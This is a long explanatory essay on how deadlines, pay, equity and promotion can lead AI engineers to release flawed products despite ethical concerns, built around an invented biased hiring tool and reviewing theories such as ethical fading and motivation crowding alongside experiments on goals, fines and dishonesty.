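# How organisational incentives can override engineers' ethical values in AI development

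## How engineering work is directed and rewarded in AI companies

Engineers who build AI systems make decisions that affect people outside the company, such as which data to train on, which errors to tolerate and when a product is good enough to release. They are also employees, so someone else sets their deadlines, rates their work and can end their employment. Each of these powers creates an organisational incentive, which is anything in a workplace that makes one option more advantageous than another to the person choosing. When incentives conflict with an engineer's ethical views, the result can be crowding out, in which the engineer still holds the concern but it no longer influences what gets built.

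Many ethical concerns about AI fall under responsible AI (RAI), the industry's name for work on the fairness, safety, privacy, transparency and accountability of AI systems. Large companies often employ RAI specialists separately from the engineers who build the products.

In an invented case, a software company is nine days from releasing a tool that ranks job applicants when an engineer running the final tests finds that it marks applicants down for any gap of a year or more in their work history. Women are more likely than men to have such gaps because they took time out to raise children, so the tool will rank many of them lower. She thinks she can fix the problem, but retraining the model and repeating the tests would take three weeks, which would run past the planned release date.

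### Who can advise and who can stop the release

An engineer who finds a flaw can report it and propose a fix, but she usually cannot change the release date. She could refuse to sign off on her own part of the code, though a colleague can often sign off on it instead.

So she goes to the product manager. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, place product managers between senior leadership and the team, with control over what the team works on and which resources it gets. Engineers and ethics staff therefore tend to see product managers as the decision-makers, although product managers describe their own power more modestly. Her product manager could ask for a delay, release the tool and promise a fix in the next version, or release it with the work-history feature switched off. Companies usually judge product managers on what they release and how many people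 use it, so asking for a delay would hurt the product manager's own evaluation the most.

The product manager may also bring in a responsible AI specialist. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes "champions" inside the company's product groups who help teams apply its internal standard, with division-level leaders and a council of senior executives above them. A central Office of Responsible AI works with product teams on what Microsoft calls sensitive uses. These include systems with a consequential effect on a person's legal status or life opportunities, which would cover a tool that ranks job applicants. Microsoft counted more than 450 sensitive-use reviews and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026.

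A specialist who reviews a product may not have stop authority, the formal power to delay or block its release. The specialist's job is to find flaws, but one who depends on product teams to share their plans early also has a reason to avoid a reputation for causing delays.

Executives usually hold the authority to stop a release. At OpenAI, one of the frontier labs (the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models), the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has a Safety Advisory Group review the evidence on a new model and recommend what to do. The chief executive or a designate makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board can reverse the decision. OpenAI announced in its *Update on safety and security practices*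 that a board committee on safety and security would share the authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of OpenAI, cites court testimony in which the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, recalled two formal requests for a delay and other occasions when the committee's questions held a model back. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework, so these details may have changed.

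These procedures are all designed for catastrophes. The 2025 framework tracks a model's capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, the severe harms include an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. In its entry for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft similarly promises to pause development and deployment if its frontier-risk process identifies a danger it cannot sufficiently reduce. If an engineer discovers that a model gives real help with a biological weapon, these procedures should bring the finding to the chief executive. A hiring tool that disadvantages mothers falls far below the thresholds, so an engineer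 who discovers that problem has to rely on other channels, starting with a product manager who has a launch date to meet.

Executives answer to boards and investors for revenue, growth and the company's competitive position, and they often hold much of their wealth in its shares. They also have more to lose from a lawsuit or scandal than anyone on the product team. This can make them more cautious than the people below them, depending partly on whether they learn of a product's flaws.

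### The ordinary incentives

Nobody needs to tell the engineer to keep quiet. The usual arrangements for managing technical staff already give her reasons to.

At many large technology companies, a manager rates each engineer once or twice a year, and the rating affects bonuses, new share grants and promotion. To be promoted, an engineer typically has to show impact, and a released product with many users is much easier to show than a harm that was prevented. If the engineer gets the launch delayed by three weeks, the delay is recorded with a date, but the applicants whom the tool would have marked down never hear about it. A manager who values her work in preventing that harm can include it in her review, but has to justify its importance in a way that a launch would not require.

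Many companies also set goals by the quarter. A three-week fix that starts on 15 September would delay a launch until 6 October, after the third quarter ends on 30 September. The product manager would then report a missed goal, as would the sales staff and any other team whose goal depended on the launch happening that quarter. The same delay in July might not have caused anyone to miss a goal.

An engineer's pay also includes equity, meaning shares in the company. A grant commonly vests in instalments over about four years, and the engineer forfeits any unvested shares on leaving. Suppose she received $400,000 in shares two years ago. Losing her job now would cost her the remaining $200,000, or more if the share price has risen. She also gains when the company does, but this probably influences her less than the risk of losing her unvested shares, since delaying one product by three weeks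 would hardly move a large firm's share price.

Raising an ethical objection can be much riskier for an engineer whose immigration status depends on their employer than for a colleague with the same values and salary. Many foreign engineers in the United States hold H-1B visas, which require a sponsoring employer. A worker who loses the job generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. An application for permanent residence often depends on the employer too, and changing jobs can mean repeating part of the process.

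Approval is harder to quantify. Her colleagues may have worked weekends for this launch. If she raises the flaw nine days before it, she loses some of the goodwill she'll need from them on the next project.

Not all of these incentives favour release. A company that sells hiring software can face discrimination claims, so its lawyers may welcome an engineer's discovery of bias. Security engineers can earn credit for finding holes before attackers do, and an employer could use the same reviews and bonuses to reward fairness testing. The effect of incentives depends on which conduct the company rewards or penalises, and how soon. The company rewards a launch within weeks, but any harm it causes may take years to surface and falls mostly on people outside the company.

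### From value to action

The American psychologist James Rest's model of moral behaviour can help explain how an incentive overrides a value. In the model, a person must notice that a situation raises a moral issue, judge which action is right, intend to take it, and act. Van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus (2022), in *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior*, use the model to argue that a sincerely held value can fail to affect conduct at any of these four steps.

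To notice an ethical problem, an engineer has to interpret the situation, see how each available action would affect others, recognise that this matters morally and feel some responsibility to respond. A deadline can interfere early in this process. Suppose a hiring model gives women lower scores because they have more gaps in their work history. If the test plan leaves no time to compare results for men and women, the engineer won't see the pattern. Even if she sees it, she may treat it as a question about accuracy, since some employers do prefer an unbroken work history. Psychologists call this second failure ethical fading.

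Judging means weighing one value against another. The engineer cares about fairness to applicants, but she also owes something to her colleagues and to customers who have planned around the release date. As van den Berg and colleagues stress, even a single value can support opposite choices. Fairness might favour delay, but it might also favour release if the recruiters who use the tool are more biased than the tool. An incentive can influence her judgement here without her noticing, by making the argument for release seem a little stronger than it is.

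Pay and job security bear most directly on the third step. She has concluded that the company should wait, and now has to decide whether to press for it even if she suffers for it. Van den Berg and colleagues list the presence of peers, authority figures, hurry and the expectations of others among the things that can weaken a person's resolve. Clinicians face their own versions of these pressures. *Ethical Challenges and Considerations in Dysphagia Management*, a review of the care of patients with swallowing disorders, includes time constraints, hierarchical decision-making and fear of litigation among the competing pressures on them.

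Finally, the engineer has to act, and keep acting when her first attempt fails. She files a report, and the product manager schedules the fix for the next version. She writes to the responsible AI specialist, who agrees with her but has no power to hold the release. By this point, her own incentives matter less than other people's. Even if she no longer cares about her bonus, the product manager can still stop her in order to meet a quarterly goal.

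Van den Berg and colleagues note that the steps do not always run in this order, because people also reason backwards. An engineer who has already decided to let the release go ahead may then find reasons to think it acceptable, and may stop seeing the gap in work histories as an ethical matter at all. In that case, an incentive that first affected her intention has also changed what she notices. Rest's model is better used as a list of places to look for the effects of incentives than as a record of what happened in someone's head.

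### Not seeing, not choosing, not being able

Suppose the team releases the tool on 24 September with the flaw in it. An outsider would know only that capable people released an unfair product. This could have happened in at least three different ways.

An engineer may not see an ethical problem because nobody tested for one or because the result looked like a technical detail. In that case, asking her to be braver won't help. She needs a test that would reveal the problem, or a colleague who asks who will lose out.

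Alternatively, the engineer may have seen the problem and chosen to say nothing. Psychologists call the gap between believing an act is wrong and doing it anyway the judgment-action gap, a term that *Bridging the Divide*, a paper on cheating among students, credits to Blasi. In that case, more testing would not have helped, because she already had the result, but changing the rewards for silence or the penalties for speaking up might have.

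The engineer may also have objected repeatedly and been overruled. In that case she had the values and courage to object, but lacked the authority to stop the release or access to someone who had it. The company may even have had a written policy requiring fairness testing before release. If so, the episode could be part of what sociologists call decoupling, a lasting gap between stated policy and daily practice.

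When engineers see a flaw and let it pass, it can be hard to tell whether an incentive has displaced their values. Some have sincerely concluded that release does more good than delay, and they may be right. An outsider who disagrees with them would need evidence beyond the disagreement itself to show that an incentive was responsible. One test is whether the engineer would have reached the same conclusion with nothing personal at stake, but that is hard to observe from outside and not always clear even to the engineer.

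One of these histories can also lead to another. An engineer who loses three such arguments may not start a fourth, and after a few years may stop looking for flaws. A researcher who met her only then would find someone who doesn't notice problems, and could easily miss that the original cause was a lack of power.

### The kinds of evidence

Four kinds of evidence can help show which of these histories is common. Controlled experiments can show that an incentive changes how people behave, because researchers assign the incentive at random. But the participants are often students or online volunteers with only small sums at stake, and no experiment puts a participant's visa or four years of shares at risk.

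Interviews give a much closer view of the job because engineers can describe the meeting, the deadline and their reason for giving way. But the samples are small, and people who agree to talk about ethics at work may differ from those who don't. It is also more comfortable to say "I had no power" than "I wanted the promotion", so interviews may overstate how often engineers gave way because they lacked power and understate how often they did so to advance their careers. Interviews also struggle to detect cases in which engineers never noticed a problem.

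Surveys reach hundreds or thousands of people and give some idea of how common an experience is, but they rely on what respondents say about themselves. A survey that finds a link between two things, such as supportive leadership and careful testing, cannot by itself establish that one caused the other.

Cases in which company staff protested, resigned or took a dispute to the press involve real careers and products, and documents are often available. Their main weakness is selection bias, because the public hears about objections that grew into conflicts but seldom about those that a manager quietly accepted or that nobody raised.

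## Theories of how incentives displace ethical motives

Psychologists, economists and sociologists have proposed different theories of how people come to act against their own ethical views at work. Under some of these theories, the engineer with the hiring tool would stop seeing an ethical problem, while under others she would see it clearly and still do nothing. None of the theorists was writing about AI companies, so their theories apply to her team only by analogy.

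### How an ethical question disappears

In *Ethical Fading*, Tenbrunsel and Messick (2004) proposed that people who do wrong for gain often deceive themselves first, so that they no longer see the act as wrong. They called this ethical fading.

Tenbrunsel and Messick named four things that make this self-deception easier, and all of them could occur on the hiring team. One is euphemism, as when the team calls the flaw a "known limitation". Another is the slippery slope, where a team that accepted a small gap between men and women in the last version may compare the new gap with that one instead of with zero. People also misjudge causes, so the engineer may blame the recruiters who rely on the ranking. Finally, she sees the decision from her own standpoint and assumes that, as a fair-minded person, she would notice if she were being unfair.

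Tenbrunsel told Notre Dame News that people expect to behave ethically, give in to a "want self" when the moment comes, and afterwards believe they behaved well. Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman (2019) later used the idea in *Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations* to explain how negotiators can behave unethically without intending to.

If ethical fading occurs, an engineer who describes a release decision on the day she makes it will talk about accuracy, customers and the launch date, but not fairness. Asking her who loses out should then change some decisions, even if her bonus stays the same. If she called the release wrong in private notes that week, that would rule out fading in her case. Tenbrunsel and Messick also expected ethics training to achieve little, because it ignores the ways people hide ethical questions from themselves.

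Fading can happen quickly in one person, but the American sociologist Diane Vaughan described a slower process that affects a whole organisation, which she called the normalisation of deviance. Her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision* examined the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986, after rubber seals called O-rings failed in cold weather. Engineers at the company that built the boosters had advised against launching below 53°F, but their managers overruled them, and the shuttle launched at 36°F.

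Vaughan expected to find "amoral, calculating managers", as she told Columbia Magazine in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The records showed instead that people at NASA consistently followed their own decision procedures. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found the same pattern before the loss of a second shuttle, this time involving foam that broke off the fuel tank.

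The shuttle's designers had not expected the booster joints to seal poorly, so the first eroded O-ring was a clear violation of the design and a warning. Engineers studied it, concluded that the joint could tolerate the damage and let the shuttle keep flying. After that, they took further erosion as evidence that the joint was behaving as predicted. Each safe return widened the range of damage they considered normal, which the board compared to an elastic waistband. NASA also downgraded the problem on paper and closed it in the reporting system the month before Challenger's last launch. The board rejected the physicist Richard Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette, because someone playing that game knows that the next shot may be fatal.

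Schedule pressure contributed to this, but it did not simply override safety. NASA stopped launches, sometimes for months, over wiring faults and other problems it had classed as serious. It had not classed the O-ring and foam problems as serious, so it weighed them against the schedule. Vaughan (2006) recalled in *NASA Revisited* that when she testified about the second accident, she had found no direct effect of production pressure on the decisions, unlike in the first. The board's final report gave schedule and budget more weight. However, its support for her theory is not independent, because she joined the investigation and wrote a chapter of the report.

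On the hiring team, the same process might start with a rule that women's average score may trail men's by no more than two points. The first version has a three-point gap, and the team records an exception. No customer complains, so the team passes the next version with a gap of four points and the one after that with a gap of six. The lack of complaints is poor evidence that the gap is harmless, because rejected applicants never see their scores. If this theory is right, the accepted gap should grow from release to release, and newcomers should be more likely than veterans to object. The theory would not explain a team that enforced the two-point limit for years and then broke it once under a deadline.

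### How people excuse what they can still see

People generally avoid acts for which they would condemn themselves, but the psychologist Albert Bandura (1999) argued in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* that they can switch this self-condemnation off. They might redefine the act as good, obscure their own part in it, play down the harm, or blame or dehumanise its victims. Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues (1996) had earlier studied the same methods empirically in *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*.

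Incentives give people a reason to justify harmful acts to themselves. An engineer who wants to launch a hiring tool that may disadvantage people with gaps in their work history might tell herself that it will get more applicants seen, or that human recruiters are worse. She might also reason that the product manager signed off, that nobody has proved an applicant lost a job, or that people should explain the gaps in a cover letter. Bandura thought justifications like the first two were the most powerful, because someone who sees a harmful act as worthy can take pride in it.

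Some of these claims might be true, and Bandura's theory alone is not enough to tell whether an engineer is giving a reason or an excuse. Knowing whether the engineer accepts the same argument from a rival company would help.

Disengagement usually happens gradually. Bandura described a prison guard who strapped down the legs of condemned prisoners at 126 executions, for an extra $35 each time. At first the guard thought about it at home, but eventually it was "just another job". Most of Bandura's examples are this extreme, so it is unclear how well they apply to a software release. Engineers may need much simpler excuses when the harm is that a stranger gets a lower score.

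Moral disengagement and ethical fading overlap, and both theories include euphemism. A direct question might help distinguish them. If a colleague asked whether the tool was fair to mothers, an engineer for whom the issue had faded would be surprised, whereas one who had disengaged would have an answer ready.

Bandura's theory also implies that people behave better when they can see the harm they cause. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, fewer participants followed orders to give electric shocks when the victim's pain was more evident. If the theory is right, an engineer who meets a few of the applicants her tool marked down should be less willing to release it. The theory would be weakened if such meetings made no difference, or if engineers who used the excuses Bandura describes released flawed products no more often than their colleagues.

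Bandura also listed diffusion of responsibility as a way people obscure their part in causing harm. A company divides a project into jobs that each look harmless, and people concentrate on doing their own job well. Group decisions weaken the sense of responsibility further because each member can attribute the result to the others. On the hiring team, one engineer chose the training data, another added work history as a feature and a third wrote the test plan, and none of them feels that they decided to disadvantage mothers. If diffusion is the cause, more problems should come to light when one named person is answerable for fairness, and fewer when more approvers are added.

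The political theorist Dennis Thompson identified a related difficulty in government, the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it becomes hard to hold any one of them responsible for the outcome. The problem concerns who deserves blame, and it can remain even when everyone involved feels responsible. All three engineers might care about fairness, yet none may know enough about the others' work to see how the parts combine. Naming one person as responsible would then do little good unless that person could see the whole system. Many hands would not explain the bias if investigators could trace it to one engineer who understood it and could have fixed it.

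### When the values stay the same

An engineer can also neglect ethical work without deceiving herself or making excuses, simply because other work pays better. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) developed the standard economic model of this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They argued that employers often pay fixed wages, even when they could reward measured performance, because a bonus directs people's attention towards whatever earns it as well as making them work harder.

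Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that when an important task cannot be measured and competes with a measured one for the same attention, the best contract may contain no bonus at all. Their main example was a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Teachers might then drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which are hard to measure. The argument depends on people doing some work without a reward, and Holmstrom and Milgrom assumed that teachers would teach some higher skills without a bonus.

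An AI engineer has a similar choice between shipping, which managers can easily count, and checking for harm, which they can't. The following simplified model is an illustration, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's own is more general. The engineer chooses her shipping effort, s, and her checking effort, c, to make this total as large as possible:

b·s + v·c − ½(s² + c²) − k·s·c

Here b is the reward for shipping and v is the value she herself places on checking. The term with the squares is the burden of effort, which rises faster the more she does. The last term is the added burden of doing both tasks, and k, between 0 and 1, measures how much the two compete for her time.

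At the best choice, a little more of either effort would gain her nothing. This gives two conditions:

b − s − k·c = 0

v − c − k·s = 0

The first can be rewritten as s = b − k·c. Putting that into the second gives c = v − k·b + k²·c, and collecting the terms in c gives:

c = (v − k·b) / (1 − k²)

Suppose that v = 1 and k = 0.5. As the reward for shipping rises, her effort changes as follows.

| Reward for shipping (b) | Shipping effort (s) | Checking effort (c) |
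|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |

Her values stay the same, since v is 1 in every row, but by the last row she has stopped checking. The units are arbitrary, and the first row is unrealistic because the model leaves out her salary and any pleasure she takes in building things. But whatever the numbers, if the tasks compete at all, a higher reward for shipping reduces checking until she stops entirely when b equals v/k.

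Stronger ethical values or more time could protect checking by raising that threshold. An engineer who cares twice as much, with v = 2, would keep checking until b reached 4. If a looser schedule reduced k from 0.5 to 0.25, the engineer in the last row would go from no checking to about 0.53, with the same values and the same reward for shipping.

Holmstrom and Milgrom noted that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by reducing the reward for whatever competes with it. If nobody can measure checking, the employer can encourage it only by reducing the reward for competing tasks. They also found that employers should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the hard-to-measure tasks to another. This is an argument for separate RAI specialists, although it does not settle whether a specialist who finds a flaw should have the authority to stop the release.

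The model would be wrong if engineers did just as much checking after their employer raised the reward for shipping, even though checking and shipping competed for the same hours. It would also be in doubt if a company cut the reward and checking did not recover.

### When payment changes the motive

Motivation crowding is the claim that a reward weakens the engineer's values, whereas in the multitask model it outweighs them. In 1970 the British social researcher Richard Titmuss argued that paying people for blood would make them less willing to give it. Separately, the psychologist Edward Deci studied how rewards affect intrinsic motivation, which people have when they receive "no apparent reward except the activity itself". Deci later developed the theory with Richard Ryan, and the Swiss economist Bruno Frey brought it into economics.

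Frey and Jegen (2000) argued in *Motivation Crowding Theory* that when people experience a payment or penalty as controlling, they feel they are no longer acting by their own choice. They may also feel that their employer doesn't recognise their commitment. They then stop relying on their own motive and work for the payment instead. An intervention they experience as supportive, by contrast, can strengthen that motive.

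Frey and Jegen put this into a short formula. A worker chooses a level of performance, P, at which the benefit of doing slightly more equals the cost. An outside intervention, E, such as a bonus, changes the chosen level P* by:

dP*/dE = (B_PE − C_PE) / (C_PP − B_PP)

The denominator is positive, so the sign of the numerator determines whether performance rises or falls. C_PE, the intervention's effect on the cost of doing more, is normally negative because a worker who slacks loses the bonus, and this raises performance. B_PE is the intervention's effect on the benefit the worker gets from doing more, and it turns negative when the bonus damages the worker's own motive. If this damage is larger than the ordinary effect of the bonus, higher pay reduces effort. Once the motive has gone completely, further increases in pay raise effort again, so a small payment may produce less effort than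 either a large one or none.

Suppose an engineer has always tested for bias because she cares about applicants, and her company starts paying staff $200 for each fairness flaw they report. If she comes to see testing as something she does for the money, she may do less of it after the scheme ends than she did before it began.

A bonus for shipping would have to work less directly, since it pays for a different task. Frey and Jegen suggested that such effects can spread to other tasks, as when children who are paid to mow the lawn then refuse to do other chores for free. In the multitask model, suppose that raising b from 0.5 to 1 also reduced v from 1 to 0.5. Checking would fall to zero instead of 0.67. If the company then returned b to 0.5 but v stayed at 0.5, checking would recover only to 0.33. If the engineer's values had not changed, it would return immediately to 1. An immediate and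 full recovery would be evidence against motivation crowding.

Some psychologists dismissed the crowding-out effect as largely a myth, while Deci, Ryan and Richard Koestner defended it for tasks that people find interesting. A later survey, *Theory and evidence in psychology and economics about motivation crowding out*, describes its practical importance as still controversial. Even a result that seems to support crowding out can have another explanation. In an experiment that Bazerman and Tenbrunsel recounted in *Stumbling into bad behavior*, an article on Almendron, people who faced a small fine for breaking an agreement cheated more than people who faced none. The fine may have weakened their motive to keep the agreement, but Bazerman and Tenbrunsel attributed the result to fading, meaning that the fine led people to see an ethical decision as a financial one.

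### When the organisation rewards appearances

A company can have a good fairness policy and still release an unfair hiring tool. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) explained how this gap between policy and practice can last. Society comes to expect certain policies and departments of any respectable organisation, and an organisation that adopts them gains legitimacy and resources whether or not they work. Their examples included research units and programmes on safety and pollution. An AI company might adopt fairness principles and a review board for the same reason.

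The policy then conflicts with the work. If the company strictly enforced a rule that every model must pass fairness tests, it would miss launch dates, and inspecting each team would produce an embarrassing record of failures. But it would lose legitimacy if it dropped the rule. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations escape this conflict by decoupling their policies from their work. Such organisations leave the details to professionals, keep their goals vague and avoid collecting data on results. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals aim to treat patients rather than to cure them, and try to ignore information on cure rates. The release form for the hiring tool might similarly ask whether the team "considered" fairness, and the engineer could truthfully tick yes.

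Meyer and Rowan thought that decoupled organisations rely on a widespread assumption that colleagues are acting in good faith, so decoupling does not require anyone to be cynical. They took no position on whether such organisations do better or worse overall.

If AI companies decouple their ethics policies from their engineers' work, we would expect them to adopt those policies more in response to outside pressure than to harms they have found. We would also expect engineers' practices to differ widely between companies with nearly identical policies, and companies to report the number of reviews more readily than what the reviews changed. A count such as Microsoft's doesn't show whether a company is decoupling, because a company whose reviews changed its products could publish one too. Evidence that a company had inspected its own teams, recorded their failures and delayed products as a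 result would count more strongly against decoupling.

The American sociologist Robert Jackall studied how large bureaucracies affect the people who want to rise in them. His 1988 book *Moral Mazes* drew on fieldwork among managers at a chemical company, a textile company and a public relations firm, and on case studies of 18 whistleblowers. In *Moral Mazes Redux* (2009), he argued that success in a large bureaucracy depends less on a person's work than on how bosses and peers interpret it. Ambitious people therefore learn to make others feel morally comfortable. They follow the rules that bring success at work and set aside the morality they might hold to at home or in church.

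This is easier in large companies because managers seldom meet the people their decisions hurt, and few such companies track who made which mistake. A manager who is moving up can "outrun" a bad decision and leave a successor to take the blame. In an interview with Laroche (2006), Jackall quoted a manager as saying, "Our horizon is today's lunch." Jackall also pointed out that the energy company Enron had an elaborate ethics code long before its collapse, and he saw no necessary connection between such codes and managers' daily conduct.

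At the hiring company, the product manager might launch on time, be promoted and move to another product before the first discrimination complaint arrives. The engineer would learn to call the flaw a "reputational risk", because her bosses respond to that phrase and find "unfair" awkward.

Jackall's theory predicts that staff will change how they talk about ethics when a new boss arrives, and that those who make their superiors uncomfortable will advance more slowly than equally able colleagues. The theory would apply poorly to a company that traced harms back to the managers responsible, even after they had changed jobs. Jackall studied managers in the 1980s, and engineers with rare skills may have less need to please their bosses. By 2009 Jackall was applying the same ideas to bankers, politicians and university presidents, and a theory this broad can be tested only through specific predictions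 like those above.

### Comparing the predictions

The theories differ most clearly on what the engineer knows when the product goes out, and on what would change her conduct.

| Theory | What the engineer knows | What should change her conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical fading | She does not see an ethical issue | A prompt that raises the issue before she decides |
| Normalisation of deviance | She sees the flaw but thinks it normal | A fixed limit, or a reviewer from outside the team |
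| Moral disengagement | She sees the harm but has an excuse | Contact with the people affected |
| Diffusion of responsibility | She sees a problem but thinks it belongs to others | Making one named person answerable |
| Multitask model | She knows that checking matters and that she is neglecting it | A lower reward for shipping, or more time |
| Motivation crowding | She knows, but cares less than she used to | Support that she does not experience as control |
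| Decoupling | She knows that practice falls short of policy | Inspection of the work itself |
| *Moral Mazes* | She knows, but has learned not to say so | Bosses who reward objections, and records of who decided what |

In the multitask model, an engineer who has stopped checking may never find the flaw in the hiring tool, so at first she looks like an engineer for whom the issue has faded. An interview could distinguish the two, because only she could say which tests she skipped and why they mattered.

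Changing the incentive would not always separate the theories. If the company stopped rewarding launches and an engineer went back to checking her work more thoroughly, the multitask model would explain the change, but so would ethical fading, because she would have less reason to deceive herself. A researcher would also need a record of what the engineer knew before the incentive changed. An engineer who saw a problem but lacked the power to fix it is a counterexample to ethical fading, and her experience fits decoupling much better.

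## Controlled experiments on incentives and ethical conduct

Most of the controlled experiments relevant to the engineer with the hiring tool were done outside AI, with students solving word puzzles, parents collecting their children and bankers tossing coins. A few involved programmers, but none of those offered more pay for ignoring an ethical problem.

### Just short of the goal

In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) tested whether people who are about to miss a goal, like the hiring team's product manager with a quarterly goal, lie about their results. They gave 154 undergraduates seven one-minute rounds of a puzzle in which they made words out of seven letters. They told one group to do its best, gave a second group a goal of nine words a round, and gave a third the same goal plus $2 for each round in which they reached it. Only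 about a tenth of people in a pilot had managed nine words.

The students then marked their own work while the experimenters were out of the room, and put their workbooks and their claims into separate sealed boxes. Nobody could link a claim to a name. But the last round used a different set of letters for each student, which let the researchers match every workbook to its claims.

| Group | Students | Falsely claimed nine words at least once | False claims in rounds with exactly eight words |
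|---|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 57 | 10.5% | 15% |
| Goal only | 44 | 22.7% | 34% |
| Goal and $2 a round | 53 | 30.2% | 48% |

Students with goals mostly overstated their results. Careless counting would not explain this pattern, because it should produce understatements just as often. Students in the paid group held the cash in an envelope and could have kept all of it, but they kept only what they had claimed to earn, apart from one who took an extra $1. Schweitzer and colleagues suggested that making a false claim made it easier for students to justify taking the money.

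The evidence that a paid goal increases lying is fairly strong for a sample of this size, but the evidence for an unpaid goal is weaker. Schweitzer and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look only for a difference in the predicted direction, and found p = 0.048 for the share of students in the unpaid goal group who lied. A two-sided test would give about 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The difference between the paid and unpaid goals was not statistically significant either, so it's unclear how much of the lying the $2 caused.

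For an AI company, the last column of the table may matter most. If the hiring team's rule allows a gap of two points between men's and women's average scores, a team that measures a gap of 2.1 is probably more tempted to report a pass than a team that measures a gap of six. A reviewer with limited time should therefore look hardest at results that only just pass. However, the students were anonymous, and Schweitzer and colleagues expected goals to do less damage where other people can see a person's results. An engineer's colleagues can usually rerun her tests, but they may not know which tests she chose not to run.

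Quartz's *Setting too many stretch goals can backfire on managers* describes a later experiment on consecutive high goals, such as those set each quarter. The researchers linked such goals to more unethical behaviour and attributed this to depletion, the idea that self-control runs down with use. Psychologists have since struggled to reproduce depletion effects in large samples, so the explanation is less well supported than the link itself.

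### When a fine becomes a price

The best-known field experiment on small penalties suggests that penalising engineers for skipping fairness tests can backfire. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a 1998 study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes arrived after the four o'clock closing time and a teacher had to wait with the child. After four weeks of observation, six centres chosen at random began charging 10 shekels, then about $2.70, to parents who were at least ten minutes late. The fine ended twelve weeks later, and the researchers kept counting late arrivals for another four weeks.

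Averaging their figures across the centres gives the following numbers of late pick-ups per centre per week.

| | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled where parents were fined for it and did not fall when the fine ended. This looks like motivation crowding. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting could now regard the extra time as something they bought, and at a cheap price, since the fine was about the cost of half an hour of babysitting.

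Gneezy and Rustichini also offered an explanation that does not require any change in the parents' values. The contract with the centre did not say what would happen to parents who were often late, and a cautious parent might have feared losing their child's place. Once the centre announced a small fine, parents had reason to think that nothing worse would follow. They still believed this after the fine ended, so they had no reason to become punctual again.

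If an AI company took $200 from a team's bonus for each fairness test the team skipped, an engineer who had run the tests out of concern for applicants might start to see skipping one as a $200 expense. An engineer who had run them because she feared for her career would learn that the penalty is only $200. A credible threat of something worse might get the second engineer to test again, but it would not restore the first one's concern.

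Gneezy and Rustichini repeated the study in ten centres, recording each family's lateness, and let the economist Ariel Rubinstein telephone the managers to ask about the study. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005) reported the same pattern, with lateness rising further after the fine ended. The increase was largest among families who had often been late before. If the fine had mainly corrupted conscientious parents, the increase might have been largest among families who had rarely been late, though people who are often late may also have more occasions to be tempted.

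The same researchers ran this replication with the same fine, and evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Online volunteers who imagined themselves as the parents said that a fine would make them late less often, and that they would return to their old habits when it ended. People may respond differently to a real fine than they predict.

*La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) also examines how fines affect lateness, but among real parents in the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, which began fining late pick-ups at its 32 children's centres in January 2013. Late pick-ups fell by nearly 40%, from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had first consulted parents and justified the fine by the trouble lateness caused staff. It charged more for longer delays and to parents with higher incomes, and could exclude a child as a last resort. Because the town combined these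 measures and did not assign the fine at random, we cannot tell from the figures which feature mattered or whether something else changed that year, but they make it hard to argue that penalties generally backfire.

Bazerman and Tenbrunsel's example of a small fine that increased cheating comes from Tenbrunsel and Messick's *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation* (1999). In a task closer to a business decision, participants played managers in a polluting industry whose firms had agreed to run equipment that cleaned their emissions, at their own expense. Among those who saw the choice as a business decision, a strong penalty produced more cooperation than a weak one.

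Because Tenbrunsel and Messick asked people how they saw the decision as well as what they chose, their results support ethical fading more directly than the day-care studies do. For the hiring team, the danger would be a penalty large enough to make them treat fairness as a cost-benefit calculation, but too small for that calculation to favour fairness. However, the participants only played managers for the length of an experiment, and had no colleagues or careers to consider.

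### Does the workplace change people or attract them?

Jackall argued that people in large organisations set aside at work the morality they hold at home. Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal tested a similar idea in *Business Culture and Dishonesty in the Banking Industry* (2014), with 128 employees of a large international bank. They asked some employees about their jobs and the others about their leisure time. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results, with a possible $20 for each winning toss.

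The bankers who had been thinking about leisure reported winning 51.6% of their tosses, close to the 50% expected by chance, while those who had been thinking about work reported winning 58.2%. If nobody lied about a toss they had won, the second group misreported about 16% of the tosses they lost. The same reminder had no such effect on people in other industries or on students.

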